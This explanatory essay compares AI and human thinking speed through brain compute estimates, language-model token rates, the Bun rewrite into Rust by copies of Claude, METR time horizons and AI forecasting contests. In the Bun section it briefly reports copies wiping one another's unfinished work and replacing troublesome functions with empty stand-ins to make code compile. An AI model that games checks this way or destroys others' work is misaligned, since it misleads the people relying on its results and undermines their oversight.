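A chip would have the full ten-million-fold speed advantage only if it could do the work of one neural firing in one clock tick. But whether a neuron fires depends on signals that reach it through thousands of connections, at different times and strengths, and a computer may need many operations to work out the result. If it needs *k* clock ticks in a row for each firing, its advantage falls to 10,000,000/*k*.

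Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, argue that machines are much faster than neurons even when *k* is set high. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they set *k* at 1,000. They suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the strength of one neuron's signal, and that these must change 1,000 times as the signal travels, with each change depending on the one before. Transistors that switch a billion times a second could complete this sequence a million times a second. By their figures, the fastest neurons fire 100 times a second, so the machine would still be 10,000 times faster.

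Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their 1,000 steps cover only passing on a signal, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how much computation that takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in a row, because most biological computing happens in parallel. Even with 100,000 steps per firing, the machine would still be 100 times faster, and its lead would disappear only at ten million.

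The argument is weaker as a guide to real computers, because it depends on every neuron having its own transistors. At 500 transistors each, 100 billion neurons would need 50 trillion, not counting the hardware for the roughly 100 trillion connections between them. An ordinary chip holds far fewer. Computers therefore make each circuit do the work of many neurons in turn, which slows the simulation. If one circuit had to serve 10,000 neurons, the delay would cancel the 10,000-fold speed advantage.

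Yudkowsky and Soares use their figure to show what physics allows, and don't claim that any existing AI thinks this fast. They expect computers to outpace people soon after programmers work out how to make them do the right sort of calculation, as happened with pocket calculators. At arithmetic, computers are already far more than ten million times faster. A person might take five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, while a chip needs a few nanoseconds, which makes it about a hundred billion times faster. But the same chip may need hundreds of billions of operations to produce one word of a language model's answer, and then it is not much faster than a person talking.

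### How much computing does a brain do?

The circuits in real computers take turns, so how fast a computer could do a brain's work depends on its processing power, the total number of operations it performs per second. Estimates of the brain's processing power vary widely. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle put it at 10¹² to 10¹⁵ logical operations per second, as *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts. Bostrom gave a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ in a 1998 paper, and Kurzweil usually used 10¹⁶ in his 2005 book.

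The most thorough attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and considered four methods.

- The mechanistic method adds up what the brain's parts do. If 10¹⁴ connections each pass on one signal per second, and a computer needs 10 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Changing either assumption by a factor of ten changes the answer by the same factor. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.
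- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work software can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up. Carlsmith gives this less weight, because it isn't clear how much of the visual cortex's work the software reproduces or whether the rest of the brain resembles the retina.
- The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP stands for at least one erased bit, the brain's work cannot amount to more FLOP per second than that.
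- The communication method reasons from how much information moves around inside the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not check the estimates.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. He calls his numbers "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and admits that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates are for matching what a brain can do, while Sandberg and Bostrom's higher range, which starts at 10¹⁸, is for emulating a particular brain.

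Nvidia's V100, a chip made for AI work, cost about 10,000 dollars in 2020 and could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, according to Carlsmith. That is 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, so dividing each estimate by 10¹⁰ gives the cost in dollars of hardware that fast. The conversion is approximate because the older estimates count "operations" or "calculations", some of which are simpler than a FLOP.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost of that much power in 2020 |
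|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 100 to 100,000 dollars |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 10,000 to 10 million dollars |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 1 million dollars |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 1,000 to 10 million dollars |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 dollars |

Kurzweil forecast that 1,000 dollars would buy a brain's worth of computation by about 2020. At V100 prices, 1,000 dollars bought a thousandth of the computation needed by his own estimate, and a hundredth by Carlsmith's. The forecast came true on time only if matching the brain takes 10¹³ operations per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

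Gaming cards offered more computing power per dollar than data-centre chips. The RTX 3090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in September 2020 for about 1,500 dollars, was roughly as fast as a V100 at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. At that price, 1,000 dollars bought about 7 percent of a brain's computing power by Carlsmith's central estimate and 0.7 percent by Kurzweil's. So Kurzweil was too optimistic by a factor of between 15 and 1,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the rate he gives in his 2024 book, his prediction was about five to thirteen years early.

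In the same book Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", and he points to the steady exponential growth of computing power per dollar. Even if such growth continues for decades, a forecast based on it can fail because the forecaster assumed too short a doubling time or underestimated the brain's computing power.

Missing the 1,000-dollar target matters little to a large company. Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022 that costs tens of thousands of dollars, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost a billion dollars and does about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, already exceeded the top of his plausible range in 2020.

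A machine that did a brain's work 10,000 times faster, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, would need 10¹⁹ FLOP per second by the same estimate. Ten thousand H100s could do that much arithmetic, but they would have to work together as one mind. A one-millisecond delay between two parts of the brain would have to shrink to a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. The machine would therefore have to fit inside a large hall, and its chips would have to pass signals faster than ordinary data-centre networks do.

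Carlsmith warns that processing power is often not the main obstacle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing the strengths of all its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step. Training a program also takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

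### How fast do language models think?

A language model writes one token at a time, adding each to the text so far and using the longer text to produce the next. Many current models also do much of their reasoning this way, by writing out intermediate steps, so tokens per second is a fair though imperfect measure of thinking speed.

Memory slows this process down more than arithmetic does. Suppose a model consists of 100 billion numbers, each stored in one byte, and runs on a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and read 3 trillion bytes per second from memory. Each token takes about two operations per number, or 200 billion operations, so the chip could do the arithmetic for 5,000 tokens per second. But it must also read all 100 billion numbers for each token, which it can do only 30 times per second, so one user gets 30 tokens per second. Operators use the spare arithmetic capacity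 to serve many users at once, which raises the total output but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he had up to 64 copies of the company's model Claude translate a large program from one programming language to another. The copies wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, which works out to about 726 tokens per second for the group, or about 11 for each of 64 copies. Each copy was faster than this while it was writing, because the average includes time spent waiting for other programs to run. Specialised hardware can run models much faster. In 2024 the chip company Cerebras was already running some smaller models at more than 1,000 tokens per second.

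People typically speak at about 150 words per minute, read silently at about 240 and type at about 40. If four tokens make three words, the comparison looks like this:

| Model's output | Words per minute | Against speaking | Against reading | Against typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tokens per second | 500 | 3 times | 2 times | 12 times |
| 100 tokens per second | 4,500 | 30 times | 19 times | 110 times |
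| 1,000 tokens per second | 45,000 | 300 times | 190 times | 1,100 times |

A model would have to write about 33,000 tokens per second to match Bostrom's emulation, which thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. It would have to write 3.3 million per second to be a million times faster than a person.

The real lead could be smaller or larger than the one in the table. If a model needs five times as many words as a person to reach the same conclusion, a 30-fold lead in writing speed is only a six-fold lead in thinking speed. People's brains also do more than type and speak while they work. But a model that answers without intermediate steps may need far fewer tokens than a person needs thoughts, which would make the lead larger.

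Models have a larger advantage in reading, because the text already exists and they can process many tokens of it in parallel. Sumner's copies of Claude took in 5.9 billion tokens of new input, about the length of 55,000 books of 80,000 words each. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* estimates that someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280. The copies' total includes repeats, since many of them needed the same files, but even one copy's share came to about 80 books a day.

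### Ten bits per second

Words are an awkward unit for comparing speech with other activities, such as playing a video game, so the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister used bits in their paper *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, across tasks as different as typing and remembering.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second. For example, a very fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, which gives 10 bits per second. The calculation counts which keys the typist presses but not how hard, because pressing the same key a little harder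 doesn't change the text.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Zheng and Meister's estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, a hundred million times a person's output. The gap depends partly on where one measures. The million or so nerve cells that carry signals out of the retina transmit about 10⁷ bits per second, a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's figure for all sensory input.

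The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 bits per second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. A person who catches a falling cup adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking. They argue that this kind of control involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and most of the information that passes through a person. Their objection is strong against using the figure as a measure of the whole brain, but weaker against using it for the speed at which people deliberate.

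Even for deliberate activity, the estimated rate depends on what one counts. Measured by its sounds, speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages that researchers compared, because speakers of faster languages put less information into each syllable. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper comparing human speech with animal communication, also cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second based on words. Both figures are within a factor of four of Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second.

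Language model output can also be measured in bits per second. A token of English is about four characters long, so at one bit per character it carries about 4 bits. A model writing 11 tokens per second produces about 44 bits per second, and one writing 1,000 produces about 4,000. These rates are about 4 and 400 times the human figure, close to the ratios of model speed to speech in the table.

The limit also matters for Kurzweil's plan to connect brains to the cloud. All existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed equipment such as keyboards, so the equipment might cause part of the limit. But *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* raises the possibility that people also form each new choice slowly. In that case, a faster connection would not speed up the choosing. The biological part of a merged person would then still make choices at roughly its old pace, while the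 machine part worked faster.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence turned the contrast between thinking and communicating into a ratio. In *Living Together* (2017) he defines an intelligence's embodiment factor as

compute power / communication bandwidth

A mind with a high embodiment factor can work out far more than it can communicate. One that couldn't communicate at all would be, in his words, "totally locked-in". If a mind could share every thought, it would hardly be distinct from the minds it shared them with.

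At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and an output of 10 bits per second, a person does about 10¹⁴ operations for each bit they communicate. A V100 with an ordinary one-gigabit network connection does 10⁵ operations for each bit it can send. By this measure, a person's output is a billion times more limited relative to their computation, which supports Kurzweil's view that sharing may be the machines' most important advantage.

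The figure of a billion is too high for the AI systems of 2026, however, because it compares the useful information a person communicates with a machine's raw capacity. Copies of a language model that work together mostly send one another text. If the V100's only output were text at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 bits, per second, the person would be about 4,000 times more locked in than the V100. Sharing more information is also not always better. Sumner kept his reviewing copies of Claude from seeing the reasoning of the copies that wrote the code, so that it would not sway their judgment.

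### How soon is the work finished?

Sumner's project is the best-documented case of completion speed so far. He created Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Sumner wanted to move the code to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

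Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he took 11 days to produce code that passed all of Bun's existing tests, which is about 33 times faster. The tokens would have cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's public prices. But Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was assessing his own employer's product. Also, nobody had three engineers do the same work for comparison.

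Only a small part of the 11 days went on writing. At their peak the copies wrote about 1,300 lines per minute, and at that rate they could have produced the million or so lines of the final change in 13 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing stage at about two days. Sumner writes that at the end of that stage "absolutely none of it worked yet". The copies then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, get the program to start and repair whatever failed the tests. Two days after the first full test run they had cut the failing test files from 972 to 23, and the rest took several more days.

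By Amdahl's rule, writing the code faster would have made little difference. Even if the copies had written it instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days, a speedup of only 1.2 times.

Some of the delay came from the computer itself. Certain tests ran for more than a minute, one slow search could freeze the disk for several minutes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The copies also interfered with one another's work. About two minutes into the main run, one copy set aside unfinished changes, another brought them back and a third wiped them, so Sumner had to forbid the commands involved. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the copies replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He had spent about three hours preparing instructions, and he monitored the work for most of the 11 days.

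Bun was also an unusually favourable case. Its tests were written in a different language from the program, so they worked just as well on the new version, and they made more than a million separate checks. The copies could therefore find most of their mistakes without asking anyone. Checking might take much longer in work that has no such tests.

The lead also depends on when the work counts as finished. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May 2026. By 8 July he and his colleagues had fixed 19 new faults and completed 11 rounds of security review, but the new version was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had been using it since June. If "finished" means officially released, the project took at least 66 days, which makes it at most 5.5 times faster than engineers taking a year. This comparison may understate the machines' lead, since engineers would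 have needed time for the same steps after their year.

Work per hour is a more revealing measure. Sixty-four copies running day and night for 11 days would work about 16,900 hours. Three engineers, each working 2,000 hours a year, would work 6,000 hours in a year. By Sumner's estimate, then, an engineer would do nearly three times as much per hour as a copy did. One reason is that he devoted much of the copies' effort to checking. In the compiler-error stage, one copy in each group of four fixed the code, two reviewed the fix and one applied the corrections.

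An experiment on AI safety research gave a similar result. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude an open-ended problem, scored by how much of a performance gap they closed. They closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined running time, which is less than four days if all nine ran without a break. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the machines used ten times as many hours to close about four times as much of the gap. The last part of a gap may well be harder to close than the first, so this comparison could understate the machines' performance.

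In both projects the machines finished sooner because there were many of them and they ran day and night. Their advantage is more like that of Bostrom's collective superintelligence than that of a single mind thinking very fast.

Company-wide figures suggest smaller gains than the Bun project does. Individual developers at Anthropic moved ten other code packages, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long, to new languages or systems within a month. The company says such projects used to take years. Yet its engineers on average ship only eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accepts this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because more lines of code do not mean proportionally more useful work.

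### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely quoted "time horizon" for each model, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of completion speed. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length, measured by the time people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as much as its tasks could reliably measure.

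The 16 hours are how long people take to do the task. They indicate how difficult a task the model can manage, but the model itself might take twenty minutes or two days. A model's horizon could double without any change in its speed, and vice versa.

Calculating completion speed from a horizon also requires the model's running time and the time needed to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours. A model spends one hour on each attempt, with an independent 50% chance of success, and a person needs two hours to check each result. Success takes two attempts on average, so the whole job takes an average of six hours. The model is 16 times faster than a person at producing an attempt, but only about 2.7 times faster at producing a successful, checked result. If it fails at the same point every time, repeating the attempt won't help.

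### Thirty thousand agents

The number of copies of an AI model can grow much faster than the speed of each copy. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Each agent is a copy of a model that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. The agents were not equivalent to 30,000 extra engineers. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, and as fully autonomous in none of it.

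Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made roughly one decision every 80 seconds, and the group made about 370 every second. A person could keep up with one agent but would need help to follow them all.

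## Do faster thinking and more data make for better decisions?

A machine that makes hundreds of decisions while a person makes one may still make them badly. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that speed alone does not raise intelligence. His "fast thinking dog" argument borrows an example from Vernor Vinge, in which a dog is still unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2008 remark that sheer processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh did expect machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that faster processing could replace the years of experience and training that human intelligence depends on.

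### Training the dog

Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster thinker would score higher. This is true of people, who could answer more of the questions if they had longer, but not of a dog, which couldn't answer any of them at any speed.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also compares the dog to Intel's 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise speech while someone is talking but could do so if it ran faster. The comparison assumes that somebody has already written the speech program. Without that program, a faster processor still could not recognise speech.

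His best reply is that nobody has spent thousands of years teaching a dog chess. He thinks a dog might learn to play decently in that time, because its neural network is very similar to a human one. He cites a man who was missing most of his brain but had nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are more general than they look. He admits that the question will remain speculative until somebody accurately simulates a dog's brain and runs the experiment. Even if he is right, the dog would need thousands of years of training as well as a fast brain.

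Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could in time produce the others assumes a mind more capable than a dog's. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, finds the claim odd because he sees no reason why speed and quality should lead to each other if they are independent. Although processors have become enormously faster, Wilks credits the improvement in AI to better theories and algorithms and to larger capacity, not to speed itself.

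But those faster processors weren't doing AI research. A speed superintelligence could, and thousands of years of its thinking might well produce a better design. Bostrom's claim is therefore quite plausible for an engineer whose thinking is sped up, although the engineer would still have to wait for experiments. It is implausible for a dog with the same speedup.

Wilks also thinks IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 largely because it had no nerves between brain and arm and could always press the button first. In his account, this speed helped it win without improving its understanding. He adds that very fast trading programs have made fortunes, but a very fast teacher or diplomat would probably not be a great success.

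### A million times faster at chess

Chess makes it possible to calculate what extra speed buys. In an exhaustive search, a program tries every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so looking *d* moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, means examining about 35^*d* positions. If the program becomes a million times faster, the extra depth is

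log(1,000,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.9 moves

A program that could look four moves ahead could now look almost eight ahead. That is an improvement, but it is only about two more turns for each player.

Real chess programs do better because they don't examine everything. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that one reply to a second move would make it lose its queen. It can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies, because this reply already makes the move worse than the first. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as the exhaustive search. If the program examines the strongest moves first, it has to examine only about the square root of the number of positions, so it can search twice as deep in the same time.

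A program with good judgement can cut further by considering only the moves that look promising, at the risk of missing a surprising one.

| Method | Moves considered per position, in effect | Extra depth from a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 35 | 3.9 moves |
| Alpha-beta pruning at its best | about 6 | 7.8 moves |
| Three most promising moves only | 3 | 12.6 moves |

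A program that can judge a position without playing it out can also stop searching earlier. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, examined about 60 million. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It used more than a thousandth of Stockfish's computing power, because it did far more arithmetic on each position to assess it well.

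AlphaZero is also the best answer to Wilks, because its speed did turn into quality, much as Yampolskiy imagined for the dog. It learned its judgement by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. Chess made this possible because the program knew the rules exactly, so its practice games were real games, and because every game ended in a result that measured how well it had played. A diplomat practising treaty negotiations has neither exact rules nor a result like that to learn from.

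Walsh points out that the work needed to solve many problems grows faster than computer speed can. If each item added to a schedule doubles the number of arrangements to check, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. He accepts that programs usually look for a good answer rather than the perfect one, but he expects some problems to remain too hard even for a superhuman intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that plenty of problems at every level of difficulty are solvable. Both can be right, since a machine could outperform people on most decisions and still fail to find the best solution to a large scheduling problem.

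### Returns to reasoning effort

Developers can now set how long many language models reason before they answer, so testers can measure how extra reasoning affects the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus did this with questions about real events, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, its staff ran eight models, each in a standard version and a version with more reasoning. Every version received the same instructions and made five forecasts per question, which the program then combined.

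The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 256 times. Metaculus cautions, however, that the pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. The scores measure accuracy relative to the other entrants, with zero as the average. With more reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 6.2 to 8.9, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 6.5 to 8.6.

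These tests vary how much a model thinks, not how fast. If the same model ran on hardware ten times faster and wrote the same tokens, it would give the same answer in a tenth of the time. Speed improves the answer only when there is a deadline. In one minute, a model that writes 100 tokens per second can use 6,000 tokens to reason, and one that writes 1,000 per second can use 60,000. Whether the extra tokens improve the answer depends on the question and the model.

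Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about diminishing returns in self-improving machines, and their arithmetic applies equally well to extra thinking. Walsh supposes that each improvement is half as large as the one before, so the total never exceeds twice the starting level. Yampolskiy replies that the total can grow without limit even when returns diminish, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. He is right, but that series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. A machine with such returns could always improve by thinking longer, but the gains would eventually become too small to notice.

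### When more data helps

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patients return within a month, and the true share is 20 percent. An estimate from *n* records is typically wrong by about 40/√*n* percentage points. The error is about 4 points with a hundred records, 0.4 with ten thousand and 0.04 with a million. The first few thousand records therefore help a lot, but the last few hundred thousand hardly matter unless the hospital wants to study rare conditions or small groups of patients.

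Even a perfect estimate leaves a doctor unsure whether a particular patient will come back. If nothing in the records distinguishes the patients who return from those who don't, the best possible forecast for each is 20 percent. Forecasters call the remaining uncertainty noise, or irreducible error. Some of it may come from chance. The rest comes from causes that nobody recorded, such as whether the patient has someone at home to help. The hospital could reduce that part by recording more about each patient, but not by collecting the same information from more patients.

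Data can also mislead when they leave out a cause. In this invented example, a drug reduces deaths among both severely and mildly ill patients, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 270 of 900 (30 percent) | 40 of 100 (40 percent) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5 percent) | 90 of 900 (10 percent) |
| All patients | 275 of 1,000 (27.5 percent) | 130 of 1,000 (13 percent) |

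A program given only the bottom row would estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death. A million more records of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around this wrong estimate. The program could still predict deaths fairly well from whether a patient takes the drug, but a doctor who withheld the drug because of its predictions would cause deaths.

In some systems, small errors grow. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, halving the error in the initial measurements adds only two days of useful forecast. Measurements a million times more accurate would add about 40 days, because the gain grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. For the same reason, a million-fold speed-up lets a chess program look only a few moves further ahead. Meteorologists put the practical limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks, because very small errors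 grow faster than large ones.

People also react to forecasts. If a navigation app sends every driver down the empty road, the road fills up. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. In markets, a trader who finds a reliable pattern loses the advantage once others trade on it too. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the AI forecasting company Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Each system would then mostly compete against others with similar data and speed.

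Evidence from the Metaculus bots suggests that the source of the data matters less than one might expect. Eleven of them used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching for news, and one did no research. The highest-scoring search averaged 3.5 points per question and the runner-up 3.2, but the scores were too uncertain for Metaculus to name a best provider. The variety of sources may matter more. In *FutureEval*, Metaculus' summary of several seasons, winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average and the others 1.0. This correlation may not mean that extra sources help, because people who add them may also build better bots in other ways.

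Forecasters also need feedback, which they usually have to wait for. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking an AI forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7 percent after five minutes, but nobody will know the outcome until 2040. Developers can avoid some of the wait by giving a program only the news available on a past date and asking it to predict what followed. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what they know. The method can also fail with a program, because its training data may include the outcome.

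### Can AI outpredict trained forecasters?

If people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, a faster machine with more data has little room to do better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this idea in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where human limits matter a great deal. But they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

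On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest that covers a wide range of events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people finished third and fourth.

The Cup wasn't designed to compare machines with experts. Metaculus (2026) describes it as its most popular human tournament, which bots may enter but can't win prizes in. Anyone can take part, and many people answer only some of the questions, which can make a program that answers most of them look better than it is. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. So of the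 about 1,097 entrants it beat, only 21 had answered that many.

*Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such successes "exhibition results" rather than stringent head-to-head competitions. Even so, its author now thinks AI is close to human performance, and did not think so a year earlier.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their record, and the ten best bots. To avoid favouring lucky bots, it selects them on one set of questions and compares them with the professionals on another. In the spring of 2026 the comparison covered 99 questions. For each team Metaculus combined the members' forecasts, usually by taking the median, and on a question that turned out "yes" it gave the bots a score of

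100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals gave the true outcome a higher probability than the bots did. The table's last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals rated at 60 percent.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 60 percent |
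|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 54 percent |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 55 percent |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 50 percent |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 49 percent |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3 percent |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8 percent |

The professionals were ahead in every season, but their lead in 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the source of the summer figures, also found the change since spring too small to count as an improvement. Metaculus reports that in spring the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

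In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate benchmark called ForecastBench, similarly found that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore survived so far, because the bots have not greatly outperformed trained people. But they closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year. Their scores should level off at about zero if human experts are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, and keep rising if the experts are well short of it. The small change from spring to summer fits the first possibility, but two seasons are too few to tell. In February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the professionals by mid-2027.

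The machines are clearly faster. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes of that time and answered three times as many questions. Preseen's program read election results in Amharic for one Metaculus Cup question, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a 40-hour week, which makes it about 80 times faster. It also argues that people often fall back on judgement because the full analysis would take too long, while a fast machine can do the analysis. On this account, speed compensates for the machines' weaker judgement and has so far brought them about level with the best people.

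Adding more machines helps only up to a point. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer the top ten bots scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.1. The larger teams included weaker forecasters, but even equally good ones would bring little if they made the same mistakes. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error (its typical squared size) to a fraction

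*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

of what it was for one. When *r* is 0.6, ten forecasters bring it down to 64 percent and a million bring it down to 60 percent. Identical copies of one model are likely to have highly correlated errors, which limits the value of copying for this kind of decision.

A bettor can make large profits on a prediction market without being much better than an expert at predicting any one event. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. That takes nearly 16 doublings, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But he was betting against the public, not against teams of trained forecasters. A bettor who is a little more accurate than the market, or notices news a little sooner, can grow rich by reinvesting the winnings.

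Decisions also need conditional forecasts. A government considering a new policy wants to compare what will happen if it adopts the policy with what will happen if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

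Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker, for the same reason as the hospital's drug records. A forecaster may correctly say that a stock market crash is more likely if the opposition wins the election. But perhaps voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already weakening, and the opposition's victory wouldn't cause the crash. In that case, the forecast wouldn't help a voter who wanted to avoid a crash.

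Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that some customers already use its system when making trading decisions. The tournaments show that such customers may get good probabilities quickly, but they don't measure whether the customers make better decisions, which also depends on what the customers want and how much risk they can take.

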